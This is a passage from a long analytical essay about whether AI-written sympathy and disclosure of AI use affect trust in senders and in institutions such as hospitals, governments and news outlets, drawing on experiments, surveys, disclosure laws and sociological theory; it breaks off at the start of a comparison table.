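Zhu and Molnar's figure is more than three times the next largest. They tested an extreme case, in which Alex hadn't changed a word. Their participants were also judging a person who had passed off a machine's thanks as his own, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants were judging a reply presented as an AI's. People seem fairly tolerant of sympathy from an AI that is open about being one, and much less tolerant of a person who has an AI write their sympathy for them. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it fits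 what happened at Vanderbilt, where people were angry at the deans.

The penalty is harder to interpret than to measure. It might be prejudice against AI, or a reasonable response to losing evidence that the sender had made an effort. The trust might also have been a mistake from the start, which people corrected when they saw the label.

Labelling a text as AI doesn't lower every rating, as simple prejudice against AI would. Reis, Reis and Kunde's readers found advice labelled as AI just as easy to understand, and in Rubin and colleagues' studies the loss was concentrated in replies that claimed to feel or care. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), mention earlier work in which readers gave writers less credit for a text, and held them less responsible for it, the more help the writers had received, whether from AI or from a person. A cleaner test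 of whether readers object to AI itself would compare a condolence letter by ChatGPT with one by a hired copywriter. If readers minded both equally, their objection would be to delegating sympathy rather than to AI.

The loss of evidence of effort explains more of the penalty. In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, readers' estimates of the sender's mental effort, and of how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings, statistically accounted for the whole penalty, but the researchers didn't vary effort itself. They could do so by telling some readers that Alex spent an hour trying out drafts with ChatGPT, and others that he wrote the message himself in ten seconds. If effort is what counts, readers should respond better to the first Alex. Schilke and Reimann's finding about softer wording suggests that readers might still give him less credit than his effort deserves, because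 people withheld trust even from those who had used AI only to proofread.

None of these experiments recorded whether the sender cared, which researchers would need to know to tell whether the trust was a mistake. Alex doesn't exist, and Rubin and colleagues' first study had no other participant. The people in that study who felt that a stranger had shared their sadness were therefore wrong, and the people given the AI label had the more accurate view. An experiment could use real senders, let some write with AI, and later give each of them a chance to make a sacrifice to help the recipient. Disclosure would be improving readers' judgement if it mainly lowered trust in senders who turned out not to help, but if it lowered trust in helpers just as much, it would be reducing trust that they deserved.

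Until someone does this, failing Baier's expressibility test shows only that the sender depends on the reader's ignorance. A surgeon whose patient would trust him less on learning his religion also depends on ignorance, but the fault there is the patient's. A hospital can use the test to learn that it has something to hide from the families it writes to, but it still has to ask whether the families would be right to mind.

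### Duties to disclose and reasons to hide

EU law now requires some of this disclosure. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, it left Article 50 largely unchanged, and the article covers AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, emotion recognition, the sorting of people by biometric data, and deepfakes. Developers must also mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

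Several US states have laws aimed at companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours in a long one. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, with extra reminders for children.

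These laws deal mainly with machines that talk to people directly, and the experiments suggest that people are fairly forgiving of those. The laws do much less about a person who sends a machine's words under her own name. Article 50's rule on text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a human reviews before publication, as Usercentrics notes. A private letter to a grieving family doesn't appear to fall under the rule. Even if the machine-readable mark survives in the letter, the family won't see it.

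A doctor or dean can often choose whether to disclose AI use, and the penalty for disclosing it gives her a reason to keep quiet. Sahebi and his colleagues call this a disclosure paradox. Their 547 participants said it was important for writers to disclose AI use, but then thought less of the writers who had. Purcell's participants also rated open use as clearly more acceptable than secret use when they saw the two side by side, but the difference nearly vanished when separate groups judged them.

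The incentive to hide AI use depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose that admitting it lowers readers' trust in a sender by 18%, as it did for Schilke and Reimann's firms, and that exposure by someone else would lower trust by 30%. (The second figure is invented; their research shows only that exposure lowers trust more.) Hiding it then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 18/30, or 60%. The chance must be far lower than that for one email to readers like Zhu and Molnar's, who suspect nothing. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that any duty to disclose needs firm enforcement, because otherwise only the people who obey it lose trust.

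An institution is more likely than an individual to be found out, because it sends so many messages. If each family has a 1 in 200 chance of learning that a machine wrote its letter, a hospital that sends 500 such letters a year has a 92% chance that at least one family will find out. The hospital then has to explain that letter and probably the other 499.

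## How the harm could pass from single messages to institutions

Patients use the same hospital for decades while its staff changes, and many couldn't name anyone who works there. If a family learns that a machine wrote the hospital's condolence letter, it isn't obvious why they should think worse of its surgeons. Baier's test offers little help because, as she admitted, it ignores networks of trust. Sociologists have looked more closely at how people trust systems run by strangers.

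### Trust with nobody in particular in view

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, separates confidence from trust. People have confidence when they expect things to go well without considering any alternative, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose to take a risk they could avoid and could lose more than they stand to gain, for example by leaving a babysitter alone with their child. When either turns out to be mistaken, people blame something outside themselves, but after misplaced trust they also regret their own choice.

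Luhmann and Baier mean different things by trust. For Luhmann, trust depends on choice and risk and doesn't require anyone's good will. What he calls confidence is close to what Baier calls reliance. He thought that taking part in large systems such as politics or the economy "requires confidence, but not trust". A taxpayer, for example, has to deal with the tax office whatever she thinks of its motives. Luhmann's view challenges the premise that trust in institutions includes an expectation of good will.

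But Luhmann added that these systems still depend on trust wherever people have decisions to make. One patient sees a doctor as a matter of course, while another weighs the risk first. People who lose confidence in a system feel alienated and complain, but the system may carry on much as before. When they lack trust, they stop doing things such as investing money or getting treatment early. Each loss can lead to the other, in what Luhmann called a vicious circle. If simulated care damages a hospital or university, the first sign may therefore be that people stop volunteering information. A patient might not mention his drinking, or a student might not tell anyone that she can't cope.

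### The person at the counter

People rarely see how medicine or banking works from the inside, so they judge it partly by the staff they meet. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, called these meetings access points. He wrote that everyone knows they are really trusting the system, but meeting its staff reminds them that fallible people run it. Staff therefore reassure the public by their manner, as judges do by deliberating gravely and doctors by being solemn. Giddens thought the calm cheer of cabin crew probably reassured passengers as much as any number of safety statistics. Patients who see the same doctor for years can even come to trust that doctor as they would a friend.

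A bad meeting can leave people cynical, or drive them away if they are able to leave. Giddens gives the example of an investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice and moves what is left into a savings account. She could hardly stop using money altogether. Patients of the only hospital in town also have little choice, so they are more likely to become cynical than to leave.

An AI system is now often the access point where people deal with an institution. It may answer a patient's message or draft a dean's letter, and it can reproduce the reassuring manner of staff when no member of staff is there. Experts have always kept much of their work out of sight, partly because, as Giddens noted, patients would trust medical staff less if they knew about every mistake on the wards. But a patient who talks to a nurse may notice that she is exhausted or evasive, whereas a chat assistant can sound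 equally calm whether the ward is well run or failing.

In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, Onora O'Neill offered a standard for deciding what counts as damage. She said that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, and that simply having more trust is not an intelligent aim, since Madoff's clients had too much of it. In an earlier BBC essay, *A Point of View* (2012), she concluded that the practical task is to make trustworthiness easier to judge. A shop shows confidence in its goods by accepting returns without question. Professionals show that they deserve trust by taking time to listen and letting others check what they do.

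An honest refund policy is evidence that a shop can be trusted, because a shop with bad goods would lose money on it, however well its software writes. Listening is much easier to fake, because a chat assistant has unlimited time. On O'Neill's view, simulated care does harm if it makes good institutions harder to tell from bad ones, even if the total amount of trust stays the same.

Harm could reach institutions in four ways. People might catch an institution in a deception, start to discount every official expression of warmth, or trust the AI system instead of the institution. The institution might also lose the staff who cared about the public and could answer for what it did.

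### When a deception comes to light

Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital used a program to write letters of sympathy in the names of nurses who never saw them. The report will damage trust in the hospital only if readers take the letters as typical of how it behaves, and remember them when they next decide what to tell a doctor. Luhmann thought that trust in a system could collapse suddenly after an event of this kind. People can't inspect science as a whole, for example, so they may judge all of it by the discovery that researchers faked data to get a spectacular result.

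O'Neill writes that trust ratings for whole professions drop when misconduct is in the headlines but tend to return to their old level afterwards, which is a reason to doubt that the damage lasts. But she also thinks such ratings have little to do with what people do. She once heard a woman complain that she didn't trust surgeons and, what was worse, that she had to wait another three weeks for her operation. If the ratings are so loosely connected with behaviour, their recovery doesn't show that patients have gone back to confiding in their doctors.

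Luhmann himself raises a better objection. People who think badly of bureaucracies or big companies often have a considerate doctor or a bank that serves them well, and he thought such experiences might protect a whole system from losing people's confidence. A patient whose nurse sat up with her all night will probably forgive the hospital for a letter. Someone who has dealt with the hospital only through its letters and chat assistant has no such memory to set against the newspaper report. Exposure will therefore probably do the most harm to institutions that have automated most of their contact with the public.

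### A discount on all official warmth

Honest institutions could suffer too. If readers know that many institutions automate their sympathy but can't tell which ones, they have reason to give less credit to all of them, as in the signalling model. Each institution may still gain by automating, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose there are 100 institutions, and each gains 5 by automating its warm messages, because this saves staff time and pleases readers. Each one that automates also makes readers slightly more suspicious of official warmth in general, which takes 0.2 from every institution, including itself. If *n* institutions automate, each of them ends up with 5 − 0.2*n*, and each of the others with −0.2*n*.

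| Institutions that automate | Result for each that does | Result for each that doesn't | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | −0.2 | −15 |
| 25 | 0 | −5 | −375 |
| 50 | −5 | −10 | −750 |
| 100 | −15 | – | −1,500 |

The first institution to automate makes a net gain of 4.8. It causes 20 in harm but bears only 1% of it. Whatever the others do, each institution is 4.8 better off automating than not automating, so all 100 automate and each loses 15. If only one institution did not automate, it would lose even more, 19.8, because of the harm caused by the other 99.

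This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.2. If each act of automation harmed every institution by less than 0.05, they would all gain even if they all automated. Nobody has measured the real harm. Readers in Zhu and Molnar's study suspected nothing, which suggests that the harm is still close to zero for ordinary emails.

The example also assumes that every institution does the same amount of harm and that readers can't tell the institutions apart. It keeps the gain at 5 however many institutions automate, which is probably too high, since a warm letter stands out less when every letter is warm. It also counts only what institutions gain and lose, though the public may be better off if some of them lose trust they didn't deserve.

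Changing the assumptions suggests some remedies. An owner of 26 of the 100 institutions would bear 5.2 of the harm each time one of them automated, more than the gain of 5, so it would have a reason not to automate. A large public health service might be in this position. Or if readers could recognise the institutions whose staff write their own letters, the discount would not apply to those institutions.

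People might also stop paying attention to how caring institutions sound and judge them only by their refunds, waiting times and handling of complaints. By O'Neill's standard this could be an improvement, because people would be using better evidence. But a grieving family would lose the comfort they could have taken from a sincere letter.

### Trust that moves to the machine

In 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted that people would mistake AI services for friends. He based this on a distinction between two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is trust in someone's intentions. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, mostly because laws and technology make them do so. You can ask a friend to take a parcel across town or pay the post office to do it, but only the paid service can grow into a company like FedEx. When he flew, Schneier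 trusted the airline to provide a trained and rested pilot more than he trusted the particular pilot.

People confuse the two kinds of trust when they think of a company as a friend, and companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier expects AI to make the confusion worse. A government office feels like the bureaucracy it is, but an AI system talks like a person while being a corporate system on the inside. He thinks this gap is wider than any people have met before. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's owner, and users who think of the chatbot as a friendly assistant may forget how powerful that owner is. Schneier repeated the main argument in 2025.

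This would draw trust away from institutions only if people found the machine kinder or more helpful than the staff, credited the machine, and then went to it instead. A patient who has waited three weeks for a doctor's reply and gets an answer from ChatGPT in seconds might do all three. She would then be depending on a company that doesn't owe her what a doctor does. Schneier points out that doctors, lawyers and accountants have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and he wants a similar duty to cover people's data.

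A hospital's own assistant might increase trust in the hospital rather than weaken it. Because the assistant carries the hospital's name, patients may credit the hospital for the assistant's kind replies and trust the hospital more than it deserves. Trust is more likely to move away from institutions when people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. But some of those people could never afford a professional, so they had none to turn away from.

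Schneier argues mostly by analogy with brands and cartoon characters, which makes the mistake plausible but doesn't show how often people make it. His distinction also raises a problem for the case against simulated care. If trust in organisations is only ever confidence that they will be reliable, people were wrong to look for concern in a hospital's letters even when its staff wrote them. But his own example of doctors suggests that such trust can involve more than reliability, because a duty to put the patient's interests first is closer to Baier's good will than to delivering parcels on time.

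### Losing the people who cared

An institution can also become less trustworthy without the public noticing. Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make a broad version of this argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as medicine, and call a particular hospital an organisation. They argue that an institution lasts only if people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence, and that people form these beliefs through everyday dealings with one another.

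Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI systems undermine expertise, decision-making and human contact. Once a system seems good enough, financial pressure encourages managers to replace staff with it, and the staff no longer pass on what they know. When software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn that her costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason. A person in the same job could have objected to the rule. Their most dramatic example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American missile attack that turned out to be a system error. People who deal with machines all day also get less practice at handling disagreement with one another.

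They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions", and they kept the phrase in the abstract when they revised the paper in June 2026. As Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think AI does this damage while working exactly as intended, so misuse isn't their main complaint. Some of their claims about AI's limits, such as that it rarely produces original ideas, have aged badly, but their point about staff doesn't depend on them, because a very capable system could give managers even more reason to cut jobs.

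A hospital might employ a nurse to write to bereaved families and then phone them. She learns from the calls that several families had the same complaint about the night shift, and she tells the ward manager. If the hospital gives the letters to a language model and cuts her job, the families may get warmer letters while nobody hears their complaints. Their trust in the hospital could even rise as it becomes less trustworthy. This happens only if the hospital had such a nurse and cuts her job instead of giving her more time for the calls.

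Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, raised this kind of objection in a response in January 2026. In the abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work rather than as they do work. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, reports Perlman's example of people who can't afford a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all. Likewise, if a hospital never wrote to bereaved families, software that starts doing so isn't replacing a caring nurse.

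Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been fragile for some time. They also discuss Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson's proposal to use AI in bureaucracies only where particular people remain clearly accountable and staff can check that the system works. They reply that people under pressure to save money or time tend to weaken such safeguards. That is a plausible description of an overstretched hospital, but it shows a risk and falls well short of showing that AI will destroy institutions. Their direct evidence about trust is also thin. They cite a study in which 42% of workers who had received shoddy AI-generated work from colleagues came to see those colleagues as less trustworthy, which is little evidence of how patients see hospitals.

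Horwitz considers Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, because he values the paper for its attention to the roles and norms that hold institutions together. In his reading, Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey think the threat is so severe and irreversible that it calls for precaution. He thinks AI is speeding up an older decline, and he blames leaders who had been giving in to pressure for years, such as the New York Times publisher who in 2020 yielded to a staff revolt against the opinion editor, James Bennet. If he is right, a fall in trust after institutions adopt AI doesn't show that AI caused it.

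The exchange was also a small example of the disclosure penalty. Perlman opened his response by saying that he had thought of nearly all its points but that Claude was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text". Horwitz thought the response raised its main question skilfully, but he still put Perlman's name in inverted commas.

Other commentators have tried to narrow the argument. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praised the paper but wanted "Generative" added to its title, because he thought the criticism applied to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI. The paper's definition of AI is broader, however, and includes facial recognition and automated content moderation. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the contrast between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, and the case for tools designed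 for one kind of institution. For example, a hospital's drafting tool could hold each message until a nurse who knew the patient had added something of her own, and direct the family's reply to her. This would save less time but keep her in contact with the families.

### Form letters, scripts and paid smiles

Institutions used form letters and call-centre scripts to convey warmth on demand long before language models existed. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how airlines trained flight attendants to smile as part of the job, and called such work emotional labour. Hospitals, banks and airlines survived these practices, so they may also survive machine-written sympathy.

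The two practices have a lot in common. A smile that an employer pays for was never good evidence of concern, and the employer always stood to gain from it. Most passengers understood this. Giddens listed the "stereotyped cheerfulness" of cabin crew alongside the gravity of judges, and wrote that everyone involved understands that the situation calls for reassurance. People have probably been discounting official warmth for decades, so discounting it further is less likely to ruin institutions.

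However, survival is a low standard, because an airline or bank can stay in business while its customers trust it less than they once did. O'Neill thought people were more likely to trust a business that deals well with complaints than one that sends them to a helpline where staff "inflict scripted conversations". Nobody knows how much people would trust airlines and banks if these companies had never used scripts.

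Automation can also make impersonal messages harder to recognise. Callers can usually hear when someone is reading from a script, and they adjust their expectations. A machine-written letter can look personal, so people who learned to discount scripts may not realise they should discount it too. Call centres also have to pay someone to handle every call, whereas an organisation using a language model does not have to pay someone to write each letter.

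A worker can care about a customer even when reading a script. Hochschild found that flight attendants often tried to feel what they had to show, for example by imagining that the cabin was their living room and the passengers were guests. A call-centre worker who hears a caller crying can put the script aside and tell her manager that it is making people angry. But a company that punishes staff for leaving the script gets little benefit from this. Its customers might do better with an AI system that passes distressed callers to a person who is free to help.

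Hochschild also thought that emotional labour harmed workers, who could lose touch with their own feelings. Automating that labour could therefore spare some of them. But callers would be worse off if the company kept no staff for them to speak to, and paying those staff would reduce the savings that made automation attractive.

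## What experiments and surveys show about trust in institutions

A patient can distrust a letter and still trust the doctor who signed it, or distrust the doctor and still trust the hospital. In many studies of AI, researchers ask people only about the message, because a message is easier to change in an experiment than a hospital. The disclosure penalty in private and workplace messages is therefore only indirect evidence about institutions. If exposure or general suspicion harms a hospital or a government, people should rate the institution itself lower, but few researchers have collected such ratings.

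### Governments

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, did ask about the institution. About 1,200 people in the UK each read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, officials did the work, as they do now. In others, an AI system handled routine tasks, and the text stressed the benefits. The rest gave the same benefits but added a problem: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

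After each description, participants rated how far they could trust the government to act in citizens' best interests and to make quick and good decisions. Average trust was 3.21 when officials did the work and 3.71 when AI brought benefits. When the description also included any of the problems, trust fell below the level for officials. Participants' sense that they were losing control over government rose from 4.14 on a seven-point scale to about 4.5 when they read only about benefits, and to about 5.4 when they also read about a problem.

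Wuttke and colleagues expect efficient AI to win trust for governments at first, and governments to lose it later as people learn about the problems. They call this danger "failure by success". But participants in the experiment read about the problems and were not followed over time. The experiment also did not separate the effect of AI from the effect of good and bad news. The baseline text only described how officials do the work now, so trust may have risen partly because participants read that a service works well. It may also have fallen partly because they read that nobody can appeal, which would probably reduce trust in a tax office run by humans too.

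Participants' answers about the whole national government moved by half a point after a page they could finish in 30 seconds, which suggests that the answers partly reflect a passing impression. The main analysis also averages the answers to the two trust questions, though the first question is close to Baier's idea of good will and the second is about competence. People may have thought that an efficient government cared more about them, or only that it worked faster. Either way, they worried about power over decisions rather than false sympathy.

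Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, studied 20 written exchanges from the Local Leaders Message Board, a Chinese website where people write to local officials and receive replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite both sides, making the officials' replies clearer, politer and more empathetic. Then 220 citizens each rated three rewritten and three original replies on five-point scales, without knowing that AI had changed any of them.

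The rewritten replies scored 0.34 points higher for politeness, 0.27 higher for trust and 0.24 higher for making people feel heard, but only 0.10 higher for clarity. For the trust score, participants rated how much the reply added to their trust in government, so the score measured their reaction to one reply more than their general trust in the institution.

The improvement in empathy reported in the abstract comes from citizens, who were 0.27 points more satisfied with the empathy in the rewritten replies. The finding of no consistent evidence of "urgency or empathy signals" comes from 214 civil servants. They read citizens' messages, some of which GPT-4o had made calmer and politer, and rated how much empathy each one warranted. Ratings were about 0.11 points lower overall for the rewritten messages, which could be chance, but for complaints they fell from 3.50 to 3.24. If that drop is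 real, a tool that helps an angry person sound polite may also keep the official from seeing how upset the person is.

Rewriting the replies didn't change how the local governments had handled anyone's problem, so most of the added trust wasn't based on what the governments had done. This is good evidence that warm wording can increase trust in a government when readers don't know a machine wrote it. The citizens were mostly under 36 and university-educated, and they were reading other people's letters, so the effect may differ for someone waiting for an answer about their own housing.

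The British and Chinese results are compatible because the Chinese participants judged letters without knowing about the AI, while the British participants had just read about the faults of the system they judged.

### Elected representatives

Each US House member represents about 750,000 people, and members' offices can't keep up with the letters. In 2023, Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested whether AI could help them reply. According to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), participants read several replies to a voter's letter and rated whether "the legislator can be trusted". People wrote some of the replies, with or without AI help, AI wrote others, and one was a generic form letter. The researchers told only some participants about the AI.

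The AI-assisted replies won more trust than the form letter, even when participants knew about the AI, and did best when a person was involved. The form letter was a weak comparison, since it didn't respond to what the voter had said. The result suggests that people may prefer an answer they know a machine wrote to no real answer, which is often the choice a busy office faces. The experiment measured trust in the sender, but not in Congress. The GovLab also points out that faster replies may not make politicians any readier to listen. If they don't listen, voters would be trusting them more without good reason.

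AI can also imitate particular politicians. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo short biographies of 112 people who had appeared on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, about half of them politicians, and had it answer questions from the programme in their names. A representative sample of 948 British people rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers.

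"Authentic" here means likely to have come from that person, so the study measured neither sincerity nor trust. Participants gave lower ratings to real answers under the wrong person's name, so they weren't just accepting everything. But the imitations had an advantage. In 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, Herbold called the setting "a bit unfair" because the panellists were speaking live on television and the model wasn't. In 14 of 50 sampled pairs that participants had judged different in content, the model answered a question that the real speaker had dodged, while the reverse happened in only two.

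A believable imitation can still misrepresent someone. In 13 of those 50 pairs, the model took a different position from the real speaker. Herbold and colleagues estimate from this that about 13% of all the imitations did so. A voter could trust or distrust a politician because of something the politician never said. The study didn't measure people's trust in politicians after learning about the imitations, so it doesn't show whether learning about them would make people doubt real statements.

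### Hospitals and health agencies

A study of AI-drafted replies at Duke University's health system comes closer to simulated care. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2023 survey of 1,455 members of a volunteer panel, nearly all of them current or former patients. Participants read imagined exchanges about a repeat prescription, a drug's side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Either doctors or GPT-3.5 had written the replies. Some replies had a label, sometimes false, naming a human or an AI as the author, and others had no label.

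On five-point scales, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher than the doctors' for satisfaction and 0.28 higher for usefulness. The largest difference, 0.43 points, was in how cared for readers felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had really written the reply, so an AI reply labelled as AI would still score about 0.17 points higher for satisfaction than a doctor's reply labelled as human. The AI label lowered satisfaction no more for the possible cancer than for the prescription. Readers reacted to unlabelled replies much as they did to those with a human label, probably because they assumed a person had written them.

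The AI's replies were longer and more detailed than the doctors'. Readers may have felt cared for because they thought someone had taken trouble over the answer, and if so, the length and detail were a false sign of effort. But the survey didn't measure trust in the doctor or Duke. The members who responded were older and better educated than those who didn't, and GPT-3.5 is now several generations old.

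This gap is common in health research. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a November 2026 commentary on a review of AI empathy in health care, notes that none of the reviewed studies measured trust directly. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review of research on public attitudes, found that trust in organisations such as Britain's National Health Service came up in only four studies, about 10% of the total. Experiments with unedited AI replies may also not reflect what patients receive. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials seldom used AI drafts, and nearly always had to edit the ones they used before sending them.

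A study from August 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, is relevant to Schneier's worry that people will transfer their trust to machines. Patients who used AI to diagnose themselves and found that it agreed with their doctors tended to trust physicians more. Those who already trusted their doctors may have been more inclined to see agreement, so the study doesn't show that AI strengthened their trust. But it also doesn't support the idea that people who consult AI generally turn against doctors.

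The most direct test of trust in a health institution comes from *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 American adults four real posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on subjects such as antibiotics and skin cancer. Some participants saw the posts labelled as generated or edited by AI. Others read only afterwards, in a notice about supposed news reports, that the CDC had used AI and decided not to disclose it.

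People who learned late rated the CDC's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw the label from the start. The average across all participants was 5.51, so the group that learned late probably still rated the CDC above the midpoint. The paper is inconsistent about whether an early label harmed the CDC. In the results section, trustworthiness and expertise fall slightly with disclosure, but according to the discussion, early disclosure affected only the credibility of the posts.

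The early labels also made people learn less from the posts. Long and colleagues report a 17% loss, but this appears to be a fall in the odds of a correct answer rather than in the share of correct answers. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, and reducing the odds by 17% would lower that to about 76%.

Schilke and Reimann found that exposure does more damage than admission, and the experiment extends that finding to an institution. It doesn't show that simulated care does damage, because the posts gave medical advice and the supposed scandal was about concealment. The researchers also took their rating questions from a questionnaire by James McCroskey and Jason Teven that measures competence, trustworthiness and good will separately, but they left out the questions on good will.

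### News organisations

Readers want a newspaper to be accurate more than they want it to care about them, so research on news provides little evidence about simulated care. But it helps show whether doubts about an article spread to its publisher.

In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with 683 people, a method that randomly varies several features of a description to estimate the effect of each. Every kind of AI disclosure they tested made the news seem less trustworthy. The size of the effect depended on the task AI had done, readers' politics and their knowledge of AI in journalism. The abstract reports no trust ratings for the news publishers.

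Research in newsrooms also found that disclosing AI use reduced trust. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a project with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. According to WVXU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026), 42% of people surveyed said a disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, although 94% in an earlier survey had wanted journalists to disclose AI use.

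In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) measured trust in the article separately from trust in the outlet. They recruited 40 people and analysed 34, excluding six who had missed a disclosure. Everyone first read four articles without any disclosure. In two further sessions, one group saw a single line about AI above each article. The other saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, said that a journalist had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

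| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.91 | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Trust in the outlet barely changed. Trust in articles fell for lifestyle pieces but was about the same in every condition for political ones. Fewer people wanted to subscribe after seeing the detailed notices, even though 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred them and the notices offered the kind of accountability O'Neill recommends. Perhaps the extra detail mainly drew attention to how much work the AI had done.

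These results are only suggestive. Judging from the figures, just 18 people saw the detailed notices, and four of them would have subscribed when AI had written most of the articles. Everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so some may have grown tired or bored by the later sessions. The outlets were also fictional, and years of experience with a real outlet could soften a bad impression or make it feel like a betrayal.

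*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), a larger experiment with 997 people, found a similar effect of late disclosure to the CDC study. In its preliminary results, participants who learned later that a source had concealed its use of AI thought less of both the story and the source. The two studies differ on early disclosure. Naming AI in the byline did not significantly lower participants' opinions of the news stories, whereas early labels made the CDC's posts less credible.

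### What people expect of government AI

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, but they mostly record expectations. In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed people on how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six good outcomes. Its report *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on that survey.

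| Outcome | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were not confident about any of the six outcomes. The OECD calls this group "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of them. People counted as confident only if they chose 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, so the group includes anyone who answered 5 or "don't know" to every question. For each outcome, up to a quarter of people gave one of those two answers.

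People who trust their government tend to expect more from its use of AI, but people in high-trust countries are not consistently more hopeful about it than people elsewhere. Both findings can be true. Suppose that 70% of people in one country trust the government, and that 45% of them are hopeful about its use of AI, compared with 25% of the rest. In another country, only 40% trust the government, but 55% of them are hopeful, compared with 35% of the rest. In both countries, the share who are hopeful is 20 points higher among people who trust the government, but overall 39% of people are hopeful in the first country and 43% in the second.

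The correlation between people's trust in government and their hopes for its use of AI doesn't show that AI affects trust, because people who already distrust a government probably expect it to use any new tool badly. The OECD suggests that AI could raise trust by improving administrative services, since people who are satisfied with those services are 5.4 percentage points more likely to trust the civil service. That is also a correlation, and AI would have to improve the services first. None of the survey's six outcomes concerns whether an official who writes kindly means it, so the survey can't show how many people mind simulated care.

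### A decline that began earlier

Trust in institutions was low long before language models appeared. In polls compiled by the Pew Research Center, 77% of Americans in 1964 trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. The share was 20% in spring 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and 22% in 2024. Gallup's average for confidence in major American institutions was 27% in 2022 and 28% in 2025.

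Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues combined surveys from many countries between 1958 and 2019. They found that trust in parliaments and governments had generally fallen in democracies in recent decades, while trust in bodies that carry out policy, such as the police, had held steady or risen. Institutions couldn't yet send AI-written messages during this period, so such messages can't explain these changes. Because trust in parliaments and trust in the police changed differently, it is also risky to treat "trust in institutions" as one thing that AI raises or lowers.

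The flat American figures since 2022 don't rule out an effect of AI on trust either. Elections, prices and scandals move such polls every year, and could easily hide a small effect in either direction. A small effect on trust in hospitals might also not show up in an average that includes Congress and the banks. And a machine-written letter can do little to lower trust that is already very low, as Jackson Davis's was at Vanderbilt.

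### How to isolate simulated care

A study showing that simulated care lowers trust in an institution would have to vary how much concern the institution's messages express, let some readers discover that a machine produced them, and then ask readers how much they trust the institution. Each existing study leaves out at least one of these steps.

| Study | Messages varied in warmth | Some participants learned of AI use | What participants rated |
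|---|---|---|---|
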